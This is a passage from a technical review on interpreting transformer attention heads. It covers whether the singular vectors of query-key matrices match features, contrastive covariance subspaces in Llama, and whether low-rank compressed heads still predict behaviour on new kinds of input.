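These methods assume that singular vectors coincide with features, the directions in which a model represents particular concepts. Linear algebra doesn't guarantee this, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other and features don't have to be.

Suppose a head matches feature x₁ in the query token with y₁ in the key token, and x₂ with y₂, so that its query-key product is x₁y₁ᵀ + x₂y₂ᵀ. All four vectors have length one, and y₁ and y₂ are perpendicular. If x₁ and x₂ are 60 degrees apart, the top query-side singular vector lies halfway between them, so it blends the two features. If x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular, the two singular values are equal, and the SVD could return the features or any rotated mixture of them.

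In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) worked out when the assumption that singular vectors align with features holds. They trained a toy model that stores 20 features in ten dimensions and has one attention head. The head had to attend when one chosen feature was in the query token and another in the key token. After training, its query-key product had a single large singular value, and the two singular vectors for that value pointed along the two chosen features.

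They also proved that, in general, when a head has one feature pair to detect, its query-side singular vector is proportional to C⁻¹x₁, where C is the sum of xxᵀ over all the features x that can appear in the query token. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, C is a multiple of the identity and the vector points exactly along x₁. Otherwise, the vector tilts away from directions where other features are concentrated, so the head responds less to them. A second theorem shows that the match still holds approximately if the overlaps between features are small enough.

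When the toy model had several pairs to detect, it learned feature directions that the SVD could separate. In a run with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, the features that the head used became nearly perpendicular, and all of them aligned with singular vectors. Each pair had a different target score, which avoided the problem of equal singular values.

The result requires that features add up linearly in the residual stream, that they are spread fairly evenly or overlap little, and that the head uses no more feature pairs than it has dimensions. The researchers tested the second condition by making the toy features as uneven as they estimated GPT-2's to be. The average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 even near the upper end of the estimated range, though a cosine of 0.75 is still an angle of 41 degrees. When the head had too many features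 to detect, some features shared directions, but most singular vectors still matched a feature.

A real model's true features are unknown, so nobody can check the match directly. If the match holds, a few pieces should account for most of a score, and the researchers tested this after subtracting the average score of the competing tokens. In Pythia-160M, scores on the indirect-object task became sparser during training, until one to four pieces were typically enough. When they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, the sparsity disappeared, so a few large singular values cannot explain it.

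This is good evidence that the singular vectors are special directions for these heads, but weaker evidence that each one represents a single concept. If two features always occur together in the test sentences, a vector halfway between them would also give a sparse score.

### Functions spread over several heads

These analyses all examine one head at a time, but several heads may share a function. Suppose two heads attend to the same token, and one writes p + q while the other writes p − q. The q terms cancel, so together they write 2p. An SVD of either head's weights would find a mixture of p and q, even though the pair writes only along p. There is reason to suspect such sharing in the indirect-object task, because it involves three main name movers, and deleting the top piece of one inhibition head removes only a small part of the effect.

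In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described Anthropic's attempts to deal with this problem. They first tried to replace an attention layer with a much wider one, whose many heads would each do one simple thing. They trained the new layer to reproduce the original's output and penalised both the query-key and value-output products for having high rank. In theory, the penalty should give each independent rule that links particular tokens its own rank-one head, while keeping a function that needs many dimensions in a single head.

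Some of the new heads implemented recognisable rules, but the results were always somewhat messy. Training so many heads efficiently was difficult, and the group had no clear measure for comparing the many possible versions of the loss. They still think the approach could probably work. Its failure is weak evidence about whether attention consists of low-rank parts.

A narrower experiment gave clearer evidence that heads share features. Jermyn and colleagues built a substitute for an attention layer from 100,000 features, each of which could move information using its own combination of the original heads' attention patterns. They then restricted each feature to a single head. To reach the same error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features were harder to interpret. A separate experiment on the value vectors of two layers suggested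 that some features also extend across layers. They present all of this work as preliminary. The unrestricted version's extra freedom could explain why it fit better, but would not necessarily make its features easier to interpret.

They made less progress on why heads attend where they do. In their example, a multiple-choice question, the interesting part is how the model chooses which answer to attend to. They tried to rebuild attention scores from pairs of query and key features, with each pair contributing a rank-one term, but could not reproduce the attention patterns accurately with far fewer active terms than the head has dimensions. About a thousand features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and these handled induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

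One to four pieces were enough in Pythia, but that figure comes from selected heads on one type of sentence, while Anthropic's method had to reproduce whole attention patterns on general text. Induction also has to match almost any token with an earlier copy of itself, which takes many directions at once, as in duplicate-token head 3.0. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that rank-one terms were the wrong building blocks and moved on to features of higher rank.

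## Can the dimensions be matched to separate features?

An SVD of a head's weights produces directions that the researcher must then interpret. Lee and colleagues instead start with a named feature, such as an item's place in a list, and search the head's queries and keys for the directions that encode it. Their method, contrastive covariance, needs no training and no ready-made dictionary of features. It finds a separate subspace for each feature and the number of dimensions in each.

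### Subtracting one covariance from another

The procedure has six steps.

1. Take a query q, for example from a prompt that asks about the second item in a list.
2. Find a key k⁺ that matches the query on the chosen feature (another second item) and a key k⁻ that does not. The two keys should be alike in every other respect.
3. Collect many such triples and average the matrices q k⁺ᵀ and q k⁻ᵀ. Lee and colleagues call the two averages covariances, although they do not subtract the means.
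4. Subtract one from the other: ΔC = E[q k⁺ᵀ] − E[q k⁻ᵀ], where E stands for the average.
5. Take the SVD of ΔC. Its left singular vectors are directions in query space, and its right singular vectors are the corresponding directions in key space.
6. Count the singular values, largest first, until their squares add up to 99 per cent of the total. This count is the estimated rank of the feature.

A two-dimensional head shows why unrelated features cancel. Suppose one dimension holds an item's order and the other its word, each with a value of 1 or −1. The query is (a, b), the matching key is (a, c) and the non-matching key is (−a, c).

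| Query part × key part | Matching key | Non-matching key | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order × order | a·a = 1 | −a·a = −1 | 2 |
| Order × word | a·c | a·c | 0 |
| Word × order | b·a | −b·a | 2 × the average of b·a |
| Word × word | b·c | b·c | 0 |

The two entries that involve the key's word cancel exactly, because both keys have the same word. The word × order entry disappears only if order and word are unrelated in the queries. If the prompts usually asked about "jam" when jam came second, some of the word direction would end up in the order subspace.

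*PRISM-Δ* (2026), a method for steering a model towards highlighted parts of a prompt, uses a similar subtraction. This removes directions that behave the same way in both conditions, however strong they are, whereas an SVD of the keys would put the strongest directions first.

But a large singular value in ΔC does not mean that the head matches the feature along the corresponding directions. The diagonal entries of ΔC add up to the average score of matching keys minus that of non-matching keys, which is 2 in the example. Each singular component σuvᵀ adds σ(u·v) to this sum. If u and v are perpendicular, the component adds nothing to the average score difference, even though the query and the key both carry the feature along these directions. Interpreting the count therefore requires separate evidence that queries and keys align and that changing them changes the attention.

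### A head with known features

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on heads they had trained themselves. Each of 16 items carried one of ten labels and two hidden codes, z₁ and z₂, which were r₁ and r₂ numbers long. The query contained both codes of one item, and the head had to find that item and output its label. In one version of the task, every number in a code was 1 or −1, and in the other, the numbers came from a normal distribution.

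Random matrices A₁ and B₁ wrote the first code into the items and the query. The contrast for that code works out as

ΔC = W_Q B₁ M A₁ᵀ W_Kᵀ,

where M is the average of z₁z₁ᵀ minus the average of z₁z′ᵀ, and z′ is the code of a non-matching item. For both kinds of code, M is a multiple of the identity matrix. ΔC therefore has rank r₁ unless the head's own matrices lose some of the code's dimensions.

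The experimental results matched this as long as r₁ + r₂ was less than the head dimension, which was 8 or 16. In a 16-dimensional head with r₁ = 3, the queries and keys in the recovered subspace also clustered at the corners of a cube, as expected, since three numbers that are each 1 or −1 have eight possible combinations. Each cluster of queries coincided with the keys with the same code.

They then carried out subspace swaps, exchanging only the part of two keys that lay in a recovered subspace. If P projects onto the key-side subspace, the key k_a becomes

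k_a + P(k_b − k_a),

and k_b changes in the opposite way. Swapping both codes moved all the attention from the right item to the other one. Swaps in random subspaces of the same size moved much less, though this comparison weakens as r₁ + r₂ approaches the head dimension, because a random subspace of that size contains nearly the whole key.

### Features that share dimensions

When r₁ + r₂ exceeded the head dimension, the estimated ranks no longer matched the true ones. Most heads still chose the right label 99 per cent of the time. Accuracy dropped to about 85 per cent only for eight-dimensional heads with normally distributed codes. The heads had fitted the two codes into fewer than r₁ + r₂ dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Lee and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes this possible, because the right item only has to score clearly higher than the others.

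To show how the codes shared the space, the score can be written as z_qᵀ G z_k, where z_q contains both of the query's codes and z_k contains both of the key's. Each entry of G gives the strength of the interaction between one number in z_q and one in z_k. In heads with enough room for both codes, the large entries lay on the diagonal, so each number interacted mainly with its counterpart. In heads without enough room, numbers from z₁ also interacted with numbers from z₂, and no subspace belonged to one code alone.

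The sharing was tidier in the toy model of Franco and colleagues. In a five-dimensional head with six to ten feature pairs to detect, the sharing occurred mostly on the weakest singular direction, which handled all the pairs with the lowest target scores. Features on that direction became indistinguishable, so the head could match a feature from one pair with a feature from another. The same happened in a ten-dimensional head with up to 20 pairs.

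The two toy models probably differ because their heads had different tasks. In Franco and colleagues' model, some pairs mattered less than others, so the head could be less accurate on those. Lee and colleagues' heads needed both codes about equally. Their codes also entered through fixed random matrices, while Franco and colleagues' model could rearrange its features during training.

Nobody knows how many features typically share a head in real models. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) gathers indirect evidence that many heads do several jobs. For example, heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also take part in forming acronyms, copying text and choosing larger numbers. The study replaced attention layers with simpler learned units, and about a quarter of these units were spread over more than one original head. If features are also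 spread over several heads, counting the dimensions a feature uses in one head measures only that head's share of it.

### Categories in Llama

For their first test on a full-sized model, Lee and colleagues used filter heads, which Sen Sharma and colleagues had found to pick out list items that fit a rule. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 2,000 prompts that listed items from several categories and then named one category. They studied the three heads that attended most selectively to the items in the named category. They took the query from the last token, the matching keys from items in that category, and the non-matching keys from the other items.

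For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), ΔC had rank one. Lee and colleagues call this interesting, but the set-up makes it almost inevitable, for a reason they do not discuss. They computed a separate ΔC for each category, so every query in the calculation for fruits asks for fruits. If the remaining variation in the queries is unrelated to the keys, then

ΔC = q̄ (k̄⁺ − k̄⁻)ᵀ,

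where the bars denote averages. A single column times a single row always has rank one, whatever the head does. As with the limit that four answer options put on Chinchilla's keys, part of the low rank comes from the question.

The directions are more informative than their number. When the researchers projected queries and keys onto the span of the five directions, queries lined up with keys of the same category, apart from a constant offset between all queries and all keys. When they used 13 categories, related categories formed larger groups, such as countries with states and cities, or animals with birds. The directions therefore reflect meaning beyond the separate yes-or-no contrasts that produced them.

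In 1,000 further prompts, the researchers swapped the five-dimensional parts of the keys between an item of the right category and one of a wrong category. This moved much more attention than swapping the parts in a random five-dimensional subspace, but it did not move all the attention, so these heads also use something outside the five directions.

### Order and word identity

The second test separates two ways of finding the same token. Each prompt contains nine statements, such as "the jam is in box Z", followed by a question about which box the jam is in. A head could find the box by position, looking for the second box if the jam came second, or by its association with the word "jam". Lee and colleagues selected nine heads that attended to the right box at least 30 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 11 per cent. They used 3,000 prompts.

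| Feature | What varies | Matching key | Non-matching key | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Order of the statements; the question always names the same object | Box in the same place as the named object | Boxes in other places | Usually 2 or 3 |
| Word identity | The object's name, replaced in both the statement and the question | Box associated with the original word | Box associated with the replacement word | Usually 9 or 10 |

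The low rank of order is more informative than the low rank of the categories. The average keys for nine places could span up to eight dimensions after subtracting the overall mean, so the task didn't force the number of dimensions down to two or three. This number also levelled off as the researchers used more objects. The number for word identity is harder to judge because it is so close to the number of objects in a prompt, but it levelled off too, which suggests that it doesn't simply reflect the number of words.

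Two dimensions can represent nine places, but less precisely than eight can. Suppose nine keys of length 1 lie evenly around a circle and a query of length 3 points at one of them. That key gets 46 per cent of the attention and each of its neighbours gets 23 per cent. If the keys instead pointed to the corners of the eight-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron, the right key would get 79 per cent. Lengthening the query to 10 raises the right key's share on the circle to 84 per cent. A head that uses few dimensions for order may therefore need long vectors, or a second feature, to tell neighbours apart.

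As with Chinchilla's four labels, one line would not be enough, because only the items at its two ends can get the highest score. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) found a related code in the residual streams of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Tokens were spread out in order along one direction by entity and along another by relation, and a linear model predicted the entity and relation numbers best in the middle layers. A head that reads such a code must bend it into a curve, or combine it with something else, before it can give an item in the middle the highest score.

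The order contrast has a small flaw. The question always names the same object, say jam, so the matching key always belongs to the jam's box and the non-matching keys never do. The contrast can therefore include one extra direction that represents "jam's box" and is unrelated to order. To guard against this, Lee and colleagues tested swaps on questions about objects they had not used to find the subspace. Those swaps still moved attention, so the subspace does carry order, but its true rank could be one lower than the count.

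Swapping either the order part or the word part of two boxes' keys moved some of the attention. Swapping both moved most of it, while swaps in random subspaces of the same rank had almost no effect. So these heads seem to combine the two methods of finding the box.

Ordinary principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variance, showed order in the first few components of the raw queries and keys, but those components did not show where the head kept word identity. A researcher who compressed one of these heads to its three strongest directions would probably have found a readable code for order and concluded that the head uses only order.

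### Splitting a score among features

Once the subspaces are known, one can ask how much each contributes to a particular attention score. Lee and colleagues split the query in sequence:

q_order = P_order q,

q_word = P_word (q − q_order),

q_rest = q − q_order − q_word.

P_order and P_word project onto the query-side subspaces. The three parts add up to q, so their dot products with a key add up to the full score.

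When the two subspaces overlap, the split of the score between them depends on which one is projected onto first. Suppose the order direction is (1, 0), the word direction is (1, 1)/√2, and both the query and the key are (1, 1), so the score is 2. Projecting onto order first attributes 1 to order and 1 to the word. Projecting onto the word first attributes the full 2 to the word and nothing to order. Lee and colleagues remove order first because it has fewer dimensions, which is a reasonable convention.

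In the paper's example, the head relied more on word identity than on order, possibly just because the word subspace is larger. The breakdown also revealed errors that the final attention weights might hide. The order part gave a high score to one wrong box, and the word part gave a high score to another. Some of each score remained in q_rest.

The size of that remainder is a poor measure of how much of the head's choice is unexplained, because a remainder that is the same for every box does not help the head choose between them. The same is true of a singular direction that raises the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally. Comparing the remainders of competing tokens would be more informative than measuring the remainder for one token.

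The method also splits only the query, so the order part of the score is the order part of the query times the whole key. That score can therefore include interactions between the query's order direction and some other property of the key. This would be more likely in a crowded head, where different features interact.

### How close is this to Chinchilla's list positions?

The order subspace in Llama resembles what Lieberum and colleagues suspected in Chinchilla's correct-letter heads. In both cases a few dimensions were enough, queries lined up with keys from the same position in a list, and position did not explain everything. The Llama result is in one respect stronger evidence for a position code, because the boxes are labelled with letters such as O and Z in no particular order, so the heads could not rely on the second item usually being B.

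It is not a replication, however, because the model, the task and the feature that competes with order are all different. In Llama, the competing feature is word identity, meaning the identity of the object in the box, whereas in Chinchilla it is the identity of the label itself. The closest counterpart in the box task is a third mechanism, in which an earlier computation has already found the box and the query contains the box's own identity. Lee and colleagues describe this "reflexive" mechanism, which they attribute to Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), but do not look for its subspace.

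The box task may also not rule out that the head finds a box by its distance in tokens from the question rather than by its place in the order. If the nine statements are all about equally long, the third box always comes roughly the same number of tokens before the question, so order and distance both identify the same key. Lieberum and colleagues could largely exclude this explanation because their prompts varied in length.

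Contrastive covariance would be well suited to testing whether a head encodes position and letter separately or in one mixed code, a question that the Chinchilla work left open. With shuffled labels, comparing two keys that have the same letter, one at the right answer's position and one elsewhere, would isolate position. Comparing two keys at the same position with different letters would isolate the letter. The ranks of the two resulting subspaces and the overlap between them would then show which kind of code the head uses.

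### Low rank without content

*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* looked for heads in Gemma-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B that put, on average, at least 10 per cent of their attention on tokens a fixed distance back. In the heads it found for distances of up to four tokens, a single direction accounted for an average of more than 90 per cent of the squared length of either the queries or the keys, depending on the model. The shares were lower in other heads.

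That calculation did not subtract the means, so one dominant direction indicates that nearly all the vectors resemble their average and carry little information about their tokens. By contrast, the single direction for "fruit" in a filter head is one along which fruits differ from other items. Contrastive covariance would distinguish the two cases, because in a head with nearly identical keys, k⁺ and k⁻ are almost the same for any content feature, so ΔC is close to zero.

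What such a head can still use is distance. If all its queries are the same before the rotary embedding, and all its keys too, the score between positions i and j becomes

Σ_l A_l cos(θ_l (i − j) + φ_l),

where θ_l is the rotation speed of the l-th pair of coordinates. The strengths A_l and the offsets φ_l are the same for every pair of tokens. Each term is a wave in the distance i − j, and the head attends most to the distance at which the waves add up to their highest peak.

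Two further experiments support this. On prompts made of random tokens, the heads generally kept their pattern, and most still gave their preferred distance at least half as much attention as on ordinary text. The researchers then switched off six of the 64 rotations at a time. Attention to the preferred distance fell most when they removed fast rotations and least when they removed slow ones, which is consistent with a head that has to distinguish the token one position back from the token two positions back.

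The argument is complete only when the keys are nearly identical. If the queries are identical but the keys vary, a key's content can still raise or lower its score. The study reports that at least one of the two sets is nearly identical on average, but not always both. Low rank in the raw vectors suggests a positional function, and the random-token test makes that reading convincing.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reached a similar result by decomposing the weights of a small model. One rank-one piece of the query weights and one of the key weights interact strongly at short distances. Both pieces are largest in the head that attends most consistently to the previous token, but they extend across other heads. Removing their interaction destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended moderately or strongly to those tokens. A rank-one function can therefore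 be spread across several heads, and counting dimensions head by head would then count it several times.

A single head can also use both position and content. In a preliminary experiment, Franco and colleagues trained a toy head with rotary embeddings on three content features and one feature whose target score varied with distance. The distance-dependent feature ended up in the pair of coordinates that rotated at the matching speed, and the content features in slower pairs. All four features still aligned with singular vectors. Counting four dimensions would be correct for this head but would not show that one of them depends on distance.

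### When the researcher defines the feature

The number of dimensions a feature has depends on what one calls a feature. In Lee and colleagues' toy model, a code of three independent numbers is one feature of rank three, because they built the contrast around the whole code. But in heads with enough dimensions, the interaction matrix G was nearly diagonal, so the head processed each number separately. One could equally call the code three features of rank one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a feature may not match the unit the model uses.

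The categories in Llama raise the same problem. "Is this a fruit?" takes one dimension, while "which of the five categories is this?" takes up to five, though both describe the same keys in the same head. Similarly, if order has a rank of two or three, the head might store a place from one to nine, or it might store "near the start" and "near the end" separately and combine them.

The count at the 99 per cent threshold can also change while the head's attention stays the same. Suppose ΔC has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Its two singular values are equal, so the count is two. If the first coordinate of every query is multiplied by 10 and the first coordinate of every key is divided by 10, all scores stay the same, but the rows of ΔC become (1, 10) and (−0.1, 1). The larger singular value now accounts for over 99.9 per cent of the squared total, so the count drops to one, although the exact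 rank is still two. Small differences between counts, such as two dimensions for order in one head and three in another, may therefore reflect only how training divided the scale between queries and keys, as may differences in explained variance.

The method also cannot find a feature that nobody thought to test. Lee and colleagues would like to decompose queries and keys without choosing the features in advance, but they expect two difficulties. The features may have different ranks, so a procedure cannot look only for single directions. Two components may also make the head attend to the same token, and then they cannot be distinguished by where the head attends. For now, the main signs of a missing feature are attention that fails to move in a swap and score differences that the known subspaces do not explain.

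## Does a compressed head predict behaviour on new kinds of input?

A compressed head can match the original on every familiar input and still lack a feature that the original depends on for other inputs. To check for this, a researcher has to run both the compressed model and the original on new kinds of input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this with small models they had trained, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

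### Matching brackets

Their first model learned to continue sequences of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. It had two layers with one head each, and its queries and keys had 32 dimensions. The test was to predict closing brackets that come at least ten positions after the bracket they close.

The trained model works much like an algorithm that people had already written for transformers. The first layer computes the depth at each position, the number of brackets still open. The head in the second layer then attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which the next closing bracket must match. In this head's queries and keys, a vector's direction encodes depth and its length encodes position, so among the keys that match in depth, the latest tends to get the highest score.

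Friedman and colleagues compressed the second head's queries and keys with an SVD fitted to 1,000 training sequences, much as Lieberum and colleagues had done for Chinchilla. They moved nothing between prompts, so the original model could serve as the full-rank control. In the table, a structure is the pattern of opening and closing brackets regardless of type, so "([])" and "{()}" have the same structure.

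| Test sequences | Original model | With four-dimensional queries and keys |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures, new bracket types | Perfect or nearly so | Nearly 100% agreement with the original |
| Unseen structures | Nearly perfect | Departs considerably from the original |
| More than ten levels deep | About 75% correct | Agreement also lower than on seen structures |

The researchers found similar gaps when they replaced each query and key with the nearest of a limited number of typical vectors.

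The seen set, where four dimensions were enough, was unusually easy. There are millions of ways to nest 15 pairs of brackets, so only short sequences are likely to repeat a structure from the training data, and the longest sequence in the seen set has 30 tokens. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh sequences from the training distribution, almost all had unseen structures, and the results matched those for long unseen structures. The compressed head therefore failed on typical sequences as well as unusual ones. Length may not fully explain the gap between seen and unseen structures, because the gap also appeared for unseen structures of at most 32 tokens, although the seen ones are probably shorter on average even within that limit.

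### What the compressed head kept

On the shorter unseen structures, the compressed head tended to attend too far back, and its distance from the right position was a multiple of two. One of the strongest directions in the queries and keys separates odd depths from even ones. The compressed head kept this distinction but encoded depth less precisely than the original head.

An invented example shows why distinguishing only odd from even depths can be enough on easy sequences. Suppose one head uses the exact depth and another uses only whether it is odd or even. Both attend to the most recent opening bracket that matches.

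| Sequence so far | Depth after each bracket | Exact depth picks | Odd or even picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( [ ] { } | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | ( | ( |
| ( [ { } ] | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | ( | { |

The two heads always agree on sequences no more than two levels deep. With a third level, the simpler head can confuse depths 1 and 3 and predict the wrong closing bracket.

Friedman and colleagues also tested an eight-dimensional version on sequences more than ten levels deep. At shallower depths, it made mistakes similar to the original model's, with both often attending to brackets two levels too high or too low. Beyond depth ten, their mistakes diverged, and the original succeeded in some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the compressed version failed. The eight dimensions could therefore help explain the original's mistakes at familiar depths, but not its behaviour at new ones.

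Friedman and colleagues plotted queries and keys from the deeper sequences along the strongest directions. The new depths appeared roughly where one would expect but were poorly separated. The model may separate them along other directions, which an SVD fitted to shallower sequences discards. They acknowledge that they could not have predicted where the new depths would fall, because they had not worked out how the earlier layers compute depth.

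### A simplification that did better than the model

Another of their simplifications, one-hot attention, uses no data and puts all of the head's attention on the key with the highest score. It reproduced the original's behaviour on both seen and unseen structures, but was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper sequences. The gain was largest at great depths and where the original already gave the right bracket the most attention.

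The softmax probably explains the improvement. If the right bracket scores 3 more than every competitor, it gets 80 per cent of the attention against five competitors but only 33 per cent against 40. One-hot attention gives it 100 per cent in both cases. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting. The pseudocode for Chinchilla's correct-letter heads also selects the single best match, so it could lead to the same mistake.

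### Completing computer code

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained models to predict the next character of Java functions with at most three levels of nested brackets. The models had four layers, each with four 64-dimensional heads. They compressed one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters the original model had predicted correctly.

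Agreement was higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had never seen. The difference was statistically significant at every number of dimensions tested, although each test compared averages from only three trained models. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and Java's reserved words, which a model can often predict from the characters just before them.

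The largest drop came from a head in the last layer that appears to be an induction head. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, such a head raises the probability of "B". *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024) describes how two layers do this together.

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back. At the position of "B", it records that the preceding token was "A".
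2. At the second "A", the induction head's query looks for a position whose preceding token was also "A".
3. The key at "B" matches, so the head attends there.
4. The head copies "B" to the output.

In code, this helps a model finish a variable name that appeared earlier in the function. Compressing the head's queries and keys to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent on Java and as low as 61 per cent on an unseen language. A model that reads single characters probably has to match several preceding characters, because a letter such as "f" may occur in dozens of places. That would require many dimensions, and names in another language may depend on directions with little variation in Java.

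This result is less misleading than the one for brackets, because a researcher would already have seen from the loss of a quarter of the correct predictions on Java that 16 dimensions were too few. With the bracket head, they could not have told from the seen structures that four dimensions were too few.

Some new inputs produced no gap. Compressed heads agreed with the original about as often on deeply nested Java as on ordinary Java, perhaps because the surrounding code gives the model other clues about which brackets programmers will use. There was also no gap on one test with SCAN, a dataset in which a model translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. The training data contained the verb "jump" only by itself, and the test used it in longer instructions. Earlier work had found that models which pass this test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions fitted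 to those verbs should also work for "jump". A small but consistent gap did appear on SCAN instructions that required longer outputs than those in training.

### Narrow data or weak features?

Friedman and colleagues consider two explanations. The sequences used for the SVD may not have included the features that matter on new inputs, or those features may have varied too little for the SVD to keep them. They cite research by Lampinen and others showing that how strongly a model represents a feature can depend on how common the feature is in training and how hard it is to compute. A precise code for depth could therefore be weak even though the model relies on it for difficult sequences.

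Narrow data could well explain the gap at depths above ten, since none of the fitting sequences went that deep. It is a poor explanation for the gap on unseen structures, because the directions came from ordinary training sequences and the compressed head also failed on fresh sequences from the same distribution. It seems more likely that the precise depth code was in the data but had too little variance to be among the top four directions. Variance did not reflect how much the head depended on a direction, as with the axis that held 99 per cent of the keys' variance but never affected a score.

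If a compressed head fails on new kinds of input because the data it was fitted on were too narrow, fitting on a wider range of inputs should help. If it fails because the feature is weak, the researcher has to keep more directions or choose them by their effect on the attention scores. Friedman and colleagues did not try choosing directions by their effect on the scores.

### Does broader data repair the gap?

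Engineers who compress whole language models have tested how much the choice of fitting data matters, though they measure damage to the model rather than the accuracy of an explanation. *FLRC* (2025) compressed Llama-3.2-3B by 10 per cent with a new method and an earlier one, SVD-LLM, fitting the compression on either Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) or general web text (C4). The table shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

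| Method | Fitted on | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | Not applicable | 7.81 | 11.33 |
| SVD-LLM | Wikipedia | 14.72 | 48.03 |
| SVD-LLM | Web text | 38.01 | 29.63 |
| New method | Wikipedia | 11.39 | 25.79 |
| New method | Web text | 18.99 | 18.55 |

Each method did better on the kind of text used for fitting, though the gap was smaller for the new method. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) gives a reason. In LLaMA-7B, the most important pieces of an attention output matrix were different for Wikipedia text and maths problems, so fitting on one dataset discarded pieces essential for the other.

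The mismatch can lower performance much more than these figures suggest. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* rebuilt half of the keys and values in Llama 3.1 8B from other heads. The model's score on programming problems fell from 58.35 per cent to 39.63 with maps fitted to programming, 20.12 with maps fitted to maths and 12.80 with maps fitted to psychology. But the psychology maps slightly raised the score on law questions, from 22.25 to 24.88. This experiment tests overlap between heads, so it is only indirect evidence about low-rank subspaces.

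A mixture of data helps if it includes the right tasks. *Swift-SVD* (2026) compared three ways of fitting a compressed model for seven tests of common-sense reasoning. Fitting separately to each test gave the best accuracy, and fitting once to a mixture of all seven came close. Fitting to general web text did clearly worse, even though such text is broad. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on whether the fitting data include the kind of input that comes later, which a researcher cannot ensure for inputs nobody has anticipated.

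A mixture also makes the subspace harder to interpret. If two tasks use separate sets of three directions, a subspace that serves both needs six dimensions. If the researcher keeps only three, at least one task loses some of the directions it uses.

Other evidence suggests that the choice of data need not matter much. In *RACE*, Tenison, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2026) shortened the queries and keys of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and changing the fitting data altered most task results by less than 6 per cent. Their method keeps or drops whole pairs of rotary coordinates, whereas an SVD can choose directions at any angle. Because the method has so few options, different datasets may often lead to the same choice. *Loki* (2024) also found that keys consistently occupied fewer dimensions than the head provides, across 11 language models and three collections of English text, but a head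 can use the same number of dimensions on two kinds of text without using the same ones.

### When the head is idle on familiar inputs

A compression may also appear lossless because the head has little effect on the model's output for the test inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to classify bracket strings. The training labels fitted two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring correct nesting. A string such as "())(" distinguishes the rules because it satisfies only the first.

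The researchers then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This is equivalent to compressing all queries and keys to zero dimensions, which makes every score zero. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, but accuracy on the new strings often changed substantially. The two changes were only weakly correlated (0.24). The models may have had backup mechanisms that worked on familiar strings but not on the new ones.

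Song and colleagues found something similar in eight language models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. After they removed 50 induction heads from each, the models still did well on ordinary versions of the indirect-object task and of a task of sorting objects into categories. Removing the same heads greatly reduced accuracy when the names or categories were replaced with arbitrary symbols. The researchers suggest that the models can rely on memorised facts for ordinary prompts but need induction heads for unfamiliar symbols. The contrast does not hold for every task. In Llama 2 70B, removing 100 induction heads cut accuracy from 59 to 21 per cent on standard school maths problems and from 87 to 53 per cent on versions with symbols.

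A full-rank control does not rule out this problem, because an idle head gives the same result with compressed vectors as with full ones. The researcher first has to show that the head matters on the test inputs. Lieberum and colleagues did so by measuring the direct effects of Chinchilla's heads before compressing them.

### Evidence from larger models

Friedman and colleagues compressed one component at a time in small models, and expect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps. *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs* (2026) reports that errors accumulated with depth in a compressed Llama-3.2-3B, with the normalised squared error in the activations growing from about 0.01 at layer 5 to 0.27 at the last layer. These figures come from the data used to fit the compression, so we can't tell from them whether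 errors grow faster on new inputs.

Song and colleagues ran a low-rank test on many heads at once. They found the directions in the residual stream that the query-key matrices of several induction heads share, then restricted a quarter of all heads to reading only those directions. The models still copied repeated sequences, with a mild loss of accuracy. Removing the shared directions instead caused accuracy to fall sharply.

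This is compatible with the result for the induction head in the Java model because the two compressions differ in size. Song and colleagues kept a twentieth of the residual stream's dimensions in most models. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, that is about 205, more than the 128 that a typical head can use. The experiment therefore shows that induction heads share an input subspace, but gives little evidence about how few dimensions each one needs. Song and colleagues also derived the directions from the weights, so the directions did not depend on a particular collection of text.

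None of these studies repeats the bracket experiment in a large language model, which would mean fitting a head's subspace on one kind of input and comparing the compressed head with the original on another. The nearest equivalent is still the Chinchilla study, in which compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss when the labels were random letters. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting failures of generalisation a significant challenge for current interpretability.

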